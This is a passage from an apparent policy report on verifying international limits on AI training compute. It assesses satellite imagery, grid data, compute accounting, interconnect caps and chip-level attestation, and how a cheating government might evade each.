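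Images don't show how full the racks are or which chips they hold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in the database, applies the area's reported occupancy rate of about 76% and estimates 170 MW for the three operating buildings. Cottier and Bye inferred which chips were installed from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If a treaty capped each site at 100,000 H100-equivalents, this estimate could not establish whether Huawei was complying.

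The power estimate is the more reliable part. Epoch AI estimates its figures for computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. In one of its larger errors, it mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Chip efficiency causes more trouble, because the same megawatt can support very different amounts of computing. Google's data center in Omaha has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and could have 904,000 on 395 MW by late 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. (These conversions compare chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic.)

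| Site | H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment |
|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | about 480 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | about 840 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | about 2,290 |

A cautious verifier would assume the best chips available. At the efficiency projected for Omaha, Horinger's 170 MW could support about 390,000 H100-equivalents, nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate. Power readings can therefore give a loose upper limit on a site's capacity. A 100 MW power cap would also be uneven, allowing Google 84,000 H100-equivalents today and Huawei 48,000, and it would allow more computing power each year as chips improve.

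Power use also does not show what a site is for. Horinger probably serves many customers and applications. Aluminum smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw tens of megawatts day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 large cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

### What grid records add

Electric utilities can find much smaller loads than satellites can. Parshall examined whether American grid data would reveal clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Including cooling, each cluster draws about 26 kW, the same as 20 households. A cluster on its own meter would stand out because it runs around the clock, while most businesses close at night. In one sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kW, only six had a load nearly as flat.

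A utility has found hidden power use at this scale before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year at up to 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power leaving its substations with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

A careful cheat would hide the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, or the increase would be noticeable. On that assumption, about 235,000 American sites could hide a 16-chip cluster. But a run of 10^26 FLOP within two years would need about 131 such clusters, and inspectors need to find only one. If they visit a random fraction *f* of the possible hosts, their chance of finding at least one cluster is 1 − (1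 − *f*)^131. This chance reaches 95% when *f* is 2.3%, or about 2,650 visits a year for two years. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

Using larger clusters gives the cheat only a limited advantage, because fewer sites can conceal them. Only around fifty American industrial sites are big enough to hide the 20,000 chips that Parshall's 10^27 FLOP run requires, and inspectors could visit all of them. Smaller runs are harder to catch. A 10^25 FLOP run needs only 13 of the 16-chip clusters, which raises the number of visits needed to about 24,000 a year. All these figures assume that inspectors always find the chips when they enter the right building. If they missed them half the time, they would need about twice as many visits.

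Parshall's analysis assumes that a private group is hiding from its own government, that grid data is trustworthy, and that the group uses no off-grid power. A treaty verifier might not be able to rely on the last two assumptions. The suspect government could alter the records of the utilities it controls. Foreign inspectors could install their own meters, but the United States alone has about 200,000 of the local distribution lines that Parshall would monitor. A government could also power a data center off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that some aircraft carriers' reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for the largest site in the table above. Parshall's results therefore show that a cooperative government could police its own territory fairly well, but they give much less assurance that inspectors could catch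 a government that is itself cheating.

### Construction and equipment orders

A data center is easiest to notice during construction. At Horinger, satellite images showed land clearing in October 2023, and the first building began operating about 20 months later. Paper records can point to a site even earlier. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests looking at building permits, requests for grid connections, server imports and job advertisements. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking suppliers' records, since data centers need many specialized components besides chips.

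These sources work well on companies that follow ordinary rules. In the United States, for example, backup diesel generators normally require an air quality permit, which often states the number of generators and the capacity of each. But a government building a secret site could exempt it from permits and order the equipment through a factory or a military base.

Some hiding places would make construction easier to notice. Teague and colleagues found that a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed would be very hard to detect once running, but building it would take 75 to 100 pressure-resistant pods and a heavy power cable, which perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Repairs would also be a problem. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and ordinary industrial buildings more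 attractive to a cheater, because technicians can reach the machines and deliveries look normal.

### The limits that remote sensing can support

Remote sensing gives good support for verifying a duty to declare every site above about 100 MW, because such a site takes a year or two to build and needs conspicuous cooling and a lot of power. However, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one would be difficult.

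Satellite images would probably reveal a data center of around 10 MW if its owner was careless, but not if a government had put the chips inside a chemical plant. Below that size, images alone are close to useless, and the verifier depends on grid data and inspections.

Remote sensing can therefore help enforce a ban on training runs of 10^27 FLOP. Whether it can help enforce a limit of 10^26 is doubtful, because a run of that size needs only about 3 MW if it is spread over a longer time. It cannot come close to enforcing MIRI's limit of 10^24. Inspectors can enforce a power cap on declared sites at any of these sizes if they can install meters. Without access, they would have to estimate power from the cooling equipment, and given Epoch AI's margin of error, they could confidently accuse only an owner who was well over the cap.

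### Informants and chip records

Defenders of low limits reply that imagery was never meant to find small sites, and that spies, whistleblowers and chip records are better at finding them. They are right that an electrician who has seen racks of GPUs in a food warehouse can report what a satellite would miss. Wasil and colleagues cite the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and in one case three people shared $83 million. Splitting a cluster into small pieces also creates more potential informants. Parshall estimates that 130 hidden clusters would need at least one or two full-time technicians, besides the electricians and the 130 hosts.

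A single 3 MW site might need only a small, carefully chosen staff. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. A determined government could also stop employees from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. Whistleblowing would probably work better in the United States than in China, and Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask what they would get in return.

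The chip records behind the balance sheet described earlier limit the total amount of computing that could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million untraced. If each of those matched an H100, they would fill a dozen sites of the largest size in the table, and the records don't show where to look for them.

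Unlike counts, tips from informants are also hard for the other side to check independently. A government that accuses a rival based on a spy's report can't reveal the spy, and the rival will deny the charge. The accusation can be checked only if the treaty lets inspectors enter the building at short notice and count what is inside.

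## Can a limit on training compute be checked by arithmetic?

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a treaty can set its compute threshold either as a speed, in FLOP per second, or as a total, in FLOP. Inspectors can calculate how fast a building can compute from a list of its chips. But many treaty proposals limit the total computing used to train one model, which also depends on how long the chips ran, how efficiently they worked, and how much of their work belonged to that training run.

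### Two ways to count a run

One method starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the chips do one multiplication and one addition per parameter, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations (FLOP).

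The other method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilization would finish the same run in about 17.5 days. An honest developer's two figures should roughly agree, so inspectors can use one to check the other.

Each method relies on some information that inspectors can't verify. Inspectors who can see the model file can count its parameters, but the file doesn't record how many tokens the developer used in training. Many current models are also "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the size of the file alone doesn't show whether training exceeded the limit. If the model above used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^24, which would put it under a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

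Inspectors can count the chips, time the run with a power meter and test their peak speed against a reference chip. The problem is utilization, which ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, hardware and software, according to Baker and colleagues.

Engineers also define utilization in two ways, using either "model FLOP" or "hardware FLOP". Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Model FLOP count each operation once, while hardware FLOP include the repeats. If the developer recalculates everything it can, the factor of 6 in the first formula becomes 8, a third more. The repeats also use electricity, so an inspector who compares the first formula with a power reading needs to know how much the developer recalculated.

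### What counts as part of the run

A treaty also has to define which operations count. Two texts show how much the definitions can differ: the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The annex covers how companies should estimate whether a model exceeds the thresholds in the EU's AI Act. The most important is 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer additional duties.

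| | Scher and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | The 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher | Every operation counts equally |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count as training, with a separate, lower limit | Added to the model's total |
| Generating synthetic training data | No explicit rule | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data is public |
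| Failed experiments | Count if they update a model's parameters | Excluded if only people learned from them |
| Recalculated results | No explicit rule | Excluded |
| Merging several models into one | No explicit rule | Training of all the merged models counts |

Both texts count an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer who switches to 8-bit arithmetic finishes sooner but doesn't get a lower total. The term "floating-point operations" could create a loophole, since some 8-bit arithmetic uses integers instead. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that an American executive order, which temporarily required reports on models above 10^26 operations, avoided this by covering both integer and floating-point operations.

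The MIRI draft limits each post-training run, but its definitions leave open whether several runs on the same model count together toward the limit. If they don't, a developer could improve a model in ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each without exceeding the limit of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's cumulative rule prevents this, though inspectors would need the model's whole training history to apply it.

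In an example from the European Commission, a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts toward the training total. Without such a rule, a developer could shift a lot of work from training to preparing the data. But generating data is inference. The chips do the same thing whether the text goes to a customer or into a training set, so a verifier would have to trace where the output goes to apply the rule.

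The Commission also leaves out the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate, and of helper models that score answers during training. These exclusions are reasonable for classifying a company's product, but under a treaty, a cheating party could use any of them to mislabel computing and keep it out of the total. Inspectors would have to work out, for example, whether a supposedly failed experiment had really failed, and only a rule that counts all computing avoids such questions.

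The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of up to 30% of the reported figure. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. To be sure nobody had passed the threshold, a verifier would have to query every report above 7.7 × 10^24. The Commission can tolerate this margin because its threshold triggers extra duties, not a ban. It can also demand documents and, since August 2026, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A verifier checking a rival government has no such powers, so it would probably want a smaller margin.

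### Small clusters, where arithmetic is enough

The MIRI draft has three training limits:

- **10^24 FLOP.** The treaty bans any training run above this, apart from exceptions that its technical body may grant, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.
- **10^23 FLOP.** The treaty bans post-training above this. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training.
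- **10^22 FLOP.** Above this, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP before it starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the main limit slightly below that, partly to leave a buffer, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

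Outside monitored facilities, the draft relies on its cutoff of 16 H100-equivalents. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit. The last column uses the draft's assumptions, which it describes as realistic but optimistic.

| Limit | 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilization | 8-bit arithmetic, 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 2 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 10 weeks |
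| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 7 days |

Counting is nearly enough to check the main limit, and an inspector doesn't have to look at any software. The margin isn't large, though, because two years is also Parshall's estimate of the longest training run worth starting under a strict treaty. Newer chips would reduce the margin further, because a B200 does 4-bit arithmetic about four times as fast as 16-bit. If developers learn to train large models in 4-bit arithmetic, B200s adding up to 16 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 in about a year at 50% utilization.

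Someone could exceed either of the two lower limits with too few chips to have to declare them. Scher and colleagues accept this for the lowest limit because models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless. The gap is harder to accept for the 10^23 limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft cannot stop people from using these models, so it caps the compute they can use to modify them at 10^23 FLOP. Someone with 16 H100s could exceed that cap within six months without ever having to declare the chips.

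Lowering the cutoff would not solve this. The draft mentions 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower cutoff, which would only double the times in the table. For a 10^23 FLOP training run to take five years at 40% utilization, the cutoff would have to be 1.6 H100-equivalents, less than a single B200. For 10^22 FLOP, it would have to be 0.16 H100-equivalents, or about one H20.

Even the main limit depends on keeping clusters separate. Ten clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 FLOP in six months. The draft forbids owners from linking them for this purpose, so a verifier has to check whether the clusters are linked as well as count the chips.

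### Large sites, where it is not

At 40% utilization, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP a year. The table shows how much of that a single run would take.

| Size of run | Time, using the whole site | Share of the site's yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 4 minutes | 0.0008% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 0.08% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 0.8% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 8% |
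| 10^27 FLOP | 10 months | 80% |

If inspectors can account for the site's computing to within 3%, they can rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 10^25. To rule out a run of 10^24, their accounts would have to be accurate to better than 0.1%.

More frequent accounts would help only if the operator did its hidden training over a short period. A seven-hour run uses about 1% of a month's computing, so monthly accounts accurate to half a percent would reveal it. But the operator could spread the same run over a year and stay within the error every month. With a 3% error, it could hide nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP a year this way.

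The amount of computing that could be hidden also grows with the amount that the accounts cover. With a 3% error, a verifier could rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP in a year only at sites with fewer than about 2,700 H100s. In a country with 5 million H100-equivalents, the same error would leave about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP a year unexplained, enough for nearly 19 runs of 10^26 FLOP. A government would find it hard to combine unexplained chip-hours from hundreds of sites into one run, but a verifier who checks each site separately could miss the attempt.

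### Compute accounting

The size of the error depends on how the verifier carries out the compute accounting that Baker and colleagues propose. The declared jobs don't have to account for every chip-hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the goal as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain to carry out a violation.

The total computing time at a site is fairly easy to measure. Inspectors could put an electricity meter on the unit that powers each server and use the readings to count the hours its chips were active. They would protect the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras, read the logs on site, and look for hidden cables and generators. The owner could open a random sample of the meters to check that they recorded nothing else. Cloud companies usually bill customers by the chip-hour, so operators already know how to count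 chip-hours.

Working out what the declared jobs explain is harder. Baker and colleagues offer three methods. The simplest assumes that the operator ran its jobs efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization)

Suppose the 100,000-chip site was active for 56 million chip-hours in a month, out of a possible 72 million, and the operator declares one training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilization, the run would take all 56 million chip-hours. But the verifier has to consider that the operator may have reached 50% and used the time it saved for something else. The run would then have taken only 45 million chip-hours, and the other 11 million would be enough for another 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

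An honest operator with mediocre software and a cheat with good software would therefore submit the same accounts. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable utilization from similar jobs on similar clusters, and helping honest operators reach it. Between rivals, that help would transfer technology, but Baker and colleagues think the transfer would be limited because developers already commonly reach around 50% utilization in training.

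The second method estimates the number of operations from the power readings:

operations = power × time × operations per joule

Baker and colleagues warn that even with good sensors, there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computing. The energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the clock speed, how often the chip fetches data from memory, and the cooling. While training Llama 3, Meta found that throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Recalculating results during training adds to the uncertainty. A treaty could forbid this, but training would become considerably less efficient.

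A power reading may also fit several jobs. Suppose one server's readings fit either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while another's fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could run 200 units of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, but report 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second, which would hide half of the computing. The verifier can object that no sensible operator would assign the jobs as reported, but only if it knows how well each server handles each job.

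The third method is workload analysis from the start, because it compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce.

All three methods also depend on the declared work being real. An operator could list the same job twice, or submit code containing calculations it never ran. Baker and colleagues consider the second harder to catch. A verifier would have to inspect the code and re-run samples of the declared work, which takes machine-learning expertise.

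### What power readings can rule out

Kimpson and colleagues, who include the lead author of the RAND scheme, calculated how much hidden computing a power meter would miss. They assumed that nobody had tampered with the meter and that the declared work really took place. The verifier knows the total energy used but not how much each operation cost, so it has to accept any total that the declared work could plausibly explain. If the work really took less energy than that, the difference could have powered something else:

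hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated an upper bound on the hidden work, as a share of the maximum number of operations the machine could have done in the declared format. Each row of the table adds one condition to those in the rows above it.

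| What the verifier knows or assumes, besides total energy | Hidden computing it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | about 100% |
| The chips' clock speed and where they kept their data | 34% |
| Any hidden work costs at least as much energy as two AI workloads that the researchers tested | 7.1% |
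| The chips were in use throughout the period | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. These bounds are deliberately pessimistic, since they combine the worst case for every quantity. But in a test under the first row's conditions, the researchers hid 41% of the machine's capacity, so the true maximum for that row is between 41% and 116%.

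If the same shares held for H100s, power readings could not rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP at the 100,000-chip site. The site could perform 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at full speed, so the run would use 3.2% of its capacity. (The earlier table gave 8% because it assumed 40% utilization.) Even with the best bound, 5.9%, 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP could go undetected. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that a trusted sensor for idle power could reduce the bound to 3.0%, or about 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the 10^26 needed for the run.

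So nobody has yet shown that power readings can keep the accounting error to a few percent against a determined cheat. The three lowest bounds all require the verifier to know the clock speed, and no method for observing it is ready to deploy. The last two also depend on an assumption about what the cheat wants to run. However, the experiments covered only one type of chip, tested one at a time, and used only total energy. Kimpson and colleagues expect that additional sensors, or a closer look at how power changes over time, would tighten the bounds.

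### The precedent of the 1974 test ban

A numerical cap can be useful even if it cannot be checked precisely. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for training limits and argue that numbers prevent disputes over how to interpret vaguer language. The two countries still disputed measurements, because each estimated the size of the other's tests mainly from seismic waves, whose strength depends on the surrounding rock as well as on the bomb. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments agreed on additional measurements at the test sites.

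A large nuclear test produces a distinct seismic signal, so the two governments mostly argued about how big an explosion had been. Inspectors of a training limit would first have to establish that a forbidden run had happened, which would be harder because a run in a busy data center may not produce a distinct signal.

### Which limits can rest on counting

A limit on capacity can be checked by measurement alone, but checking a limit on one training run inside a large site usually also requires workload analysis to find out what the chips were doing.

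The exception is a site with too few chips to reach the limit. Even over two years in 8-bit arithmetic, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 20,000 H100s, while a run of 10^24 needs only about 20. If a treaty set its limit at 10^27, inspectors could check most sites just by counting their chips, and examine workloads only at the largest. With a limit of 10^24, they would have to examine workloads at almost every commercial AI cluster.

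Limiting all computing at large sites would avoid this work, but the sites would have to sit idle for most of the year. To stay under 10^26 FLOP a year, the operator of the 100,000-chip site could run it for only 29 days, and inspectors could confirm with a power meter that it was off the rest of the time. Under a limit of 10^24, the operator could run it for seven hours a year. No company would build a data center on those terms. The MIRI draft would have chips switched off as a last resort, when inspectors cannot verify their use, and would also let the treaty's technical body restrict how fast chips run.

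A less restrictive option is to divide a large site into blocks, each too small to reach the limit. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the 100,000-chip site would become 5,000 blocks of 20 chips. The operator could use every chip all year if inspectors could make sure that the blocks never exchanged enough data to train a model together.

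## What can chips and network links be made to report or block?

A treaty could set an interconnect limit, which caps the data passing between the blocks of a divided site at a level too low for large-scale training but high enough for inference. Inspectors could then check a reading on a network device instead of working out what the chips were doing. Other proposals would have the chips sign reports about their own use, or stop working when a permit expires. The main difficulty with all of these is that at least one side has reason to distrust the hardware.

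### Why training needs more traffic than inference

A developer training a large model usually runs many copies of it at once, each on different data. After every step, each copy has its own gradient, a list with one proposed adjustment for each parameter. The copies have to combine their gradients before the next step, or they would become different models. Copies that serve users don't need to combine anything, because each can answer questions on its own.

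Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. They worked under the supervision of MIRI's Aaron Scher. For each group of chips that holds one copy of the model, the traffic in and out is roughly:

training: 671 billion gradients × 2 bytes × 2 (sent and received) ÷ 10 seconds per step ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second

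inference: 72 chips × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

They round these figures to 10^11 and 10^6, a ratio of 100,000. The step time and the inference speed are loose guesses, but the gap would remain even if either were wrong by a factor of ten.

The cap has to apply to groups of chips because a model this large doesn't fit on one. Chips that share a copy of the model exchange a lot of data in both training and inference, and a group may need dozens of chips or more. Groups that large are too big for some treaties. A common Nvidia rack holds 72 chips of the B200 generation, or about 166 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, it performs about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so it could exceed MIRI's main limit of 10^24 FLOP in six months without sending any data outside the rack. It would need nearly 50 years to reach 10^26. Interconnect limits therefore suit a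 high training threshold much better than a low one.

### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two A100 chips each, joined by an ordinary Ethernet link. A program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database, which raised an alert if traffic was too high.

Training two small language models produced a steady 2 to 3 GB per second of traffic between the servers, while text inference produced around 10 kB per second. The researchers chose a limit of 1 MB per second. Under that limit, a training job that needed 2 GB per second and could not reduce its traffic would take about 2,000 times as long. The monitor also flagged a form of training designed to communicate much less.

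Image generation reached peaks of about 700 kB per second, so a busier image service might exceed the limit. Video generation caused less traffic because each video keeps the chips busy for longer. Loading a model onto the chips is a bigger problem. DeepSeek-R1, stored at one byte per parameter, would take nearly eight days to load at 1 MB per second. A treaty could allow rare bursts above the limit, or require operators to load models through a server that the verifier trusts and that checks the file first.

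The worst weakness is that the monitor is software running on the prover's own servers, so the prover controls the whole measuring system. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It also watched only some of a real server's connections. They present it as a confidence-building measure within one country, and say an average developer could hide violations from it. A limiter in a separate device would be harder to fake, and they report that the engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype that caps traffic with dedicated network processors.

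The test was also small. Its models fit on one or two chips, whereas companies spread theirs over dozens, so the ratio of 100,000 for a full-size model has been calculated but not measured. Nobody knows whether companies' real inference traffic would stay under the limit. The test did not cover the experimental jobs that take up much of a developer's computing, or other uses of AI chips such as weather simulation.

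The scheme is poorly suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favor the better ones. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference and need little traffic between groups. Methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's parameters raise a similar problem because they have smaller gradients to exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a cap would prevent either. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training covers both kinds of training, and an interconnect limit might do little to enforce it.

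Once a treaty has fixed the cap, an inspector can verify compliance by measurement alone, checking the wiring and counting the bytes transferred. Choosing the cap requires machine-learning expertise, because someone has to show that no useful training is possible under it. The parties would have to repeat that work as training methods improved.

### A design for full-size data centers

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a version for commercial sites. Lucid, a startup that develops verification methods, would cap each 72-chip rack at 125 MB per second, averaged over a minute, which is 125 times the prototype's limit. Lucid wants honest operators never to notice the cap, and it calculates that a rack processing images at full speed could need 30 to 60 MB per second. A router would also send each user's request to a randomly chosen rack, which makes it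 hard for the racks to work together on one job.

Lucid estimates that training a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its estimate for today's frontier models, would take at least 350 times as much chip time under these rules. A run of 10^27 FLOP that normally needs 69 million chip-hours would occupy 720,000 chips for about four years. An AI model generated the analysis behind these figures, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it. The multiple depends on the cap, so a cap ten times higher would reduce it to about 35.

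The design protects only against training models much larger than the racks can serve. Lucid does not claim that it prevents training a model that fits in one rack, or fine-tuning and reinforcement learning inside a rack. The design could support a treaty that forbids models larger than today's, but not one that forbids improving existing models.

Operators would also have to limit each rack to answering requests. If an AI agent needed to search the web or run code, another machine would do that and send the result back as a new request. Lucid expects most ordinary services to need only modest changes, but engineers could no longer debug programs interactively on those chips. Inspectors would have to open the servers at least once to look for hidden wireless equipment, then rely on cameras and spot checks.

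### What a chip can prove about itself

A traffic reading, like any other reading, is of little use if the prover can edit it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and grades each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The table covers those that would make hardware reports more believable. Its last column combines Ansari's grades with what manufacturers already ship.

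| Mechanism | What it can establish | What the verifier has to trust | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure identity | A message came from a particular chip | Nobody has copied the chip's secret key | In shipped chips |
| Verified start-up software | The chip started with approved software | The key, the software, and whoever approves it | In shipped chips; needs research to withstand a government |
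| Signed usage counter | How many operations the chip performed | The counter and the software that reads it | Unprotected counters in shipped chips; secure ones are designs |
| Expiring license | A working chip recently received a permit | The chip cannot run without one | Design, with a commercial precedent |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Nobody has opened the case | Nobody can open and reseal it without a trace | Needs development for AI servers |
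| Guard device | What data went into and out of the chip | The device, and the absence of other connections | Design; traffic limiters exist as prototypes |

**Identity.** Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 during manufacture, and signal-timing checks rely on keys of this kind. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests sending each chip a challenge every few seconds, so that a chip taken away and altered would miss several. But AI chips often break down, so a missed reply is only weak evidence of tampering. If inspectors only need to recognize a chip on occasional visits, a patch of adhesive glitter and a photograph of it might be enough.

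**Start-up software.** With secure boot, a chip runs its basic software only if an approved party has signed it. In remote attestation, the chip then signs a fingerprint of that software, so a verifier elsewhere can check which version is running. The software could in turn record every job and certify which code and data had produced a given model. (The word has a much weaker meaning in the debate over the American Chip Security Act. One option under that bill is "company attestations", according to Newsroom America, and those are statements from people.)

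These features have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, despite its high security certification. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD technologies. Cloud companies use these features mainly to protect customers' data. Nvidia did not intend the H100's version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, but under a treaty the likely attacker is a government that has the chip in its own building.

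**Usage counters.** The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers use those counters for debugging, and software that the owner may control can access them. A protected counter that signed its total would remove much of the uncertainty about utilization in compute accounting. Inspectors could then easily check a limit on a site's total computing, though the counter would not show which operations belonged to which training run. One design puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, using less than 1% of its area. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for protection against known attacks. Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and it would take four more years to spread widely enough.

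**Licenses.** A chip with a licensing system slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed permit. In one RAND proposal, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Licensing is the only mechanism in the table that directly affects secret data centers, because hidden chips would stop being useful when their permits ran out. However, it would work only on chips built or modified for it. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times that many frontier AI chips.

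*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing one or more AI chips in a case with a small "guarantee processor", which would sign and encrypt the data leaving the chips and could enforce rules on what they do. If anyone tampered with the case, a separate circuit would wipe the secret keys and could also destroy the chips by blowing tiny fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that a case that shows signs of tampering is enough for checking what has already happened, but that guaranteeing a chip will obey rules in the future requires a case that disables the chip before an attacker can get around those rules.

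A guard device is easier to fit outside a server than next to a chip, because links between chips can carry terabytes per second and often use proprietary technology, while links between servers carry around 100 GB per second and have more open designs. A device outside the server reveals less about what the chips are doing, but enforcing a traffic cap doesn't require that information.

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Most of what states could deploy today is ordinary administration, such as billing records, site inspections and export controls. Ansari rates networking limits as near-term when they use equipment outside the chip and speculative when they are built into chips. These ratings rely on work published up to April 2026, and in places the field has moved on. Ansari had found no quantitative study of which traffic limit would stop frontier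 training while allowing other work, but the MIRI and Lucid estimates have begun to fill that gap. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot verification system that Amodo is building on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes Lucid's test cluster of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures.

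### Who can trust a rival's chip?

Chip-based reports are most convincing when the verifier's own side made the chips, as when the United States tracks chips it has exported. A treaty between the United States and China would need reports that convince both countries. If Chinese inspectors received a signed usage report from an American data center, the signature would give them little more assurance than a statement from Nvidia, because an American company designed the chips, installed the secret keys and approves the software. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei's chips.

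Inspecting a finished chip does not solve this. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer and scan them. As with counting servers, a sample of 300 would probably catch widespread tampering but not a handful of altered chips, and destroying 300 H100s would cost about $9 million, not including the scanning. Sampling would also miss a backdoor in the official design, since every chip would match the blueprint. To rule that out, the verifier would have to examine the design, which is among Nvidia's or Huawei's most valuable secrets.

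A more practical approach is to leave the AI chip untrusted and put the check in a device simple enough for both sides to understand. Older chips with larger components and a single layer can be reliably imaged. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same open design, watch the devices being made, and open a random sample. A monitoring device could also be used to spy on the prover's data center or sabotage it. Keeping the devices off the internet would reduce both dangers.

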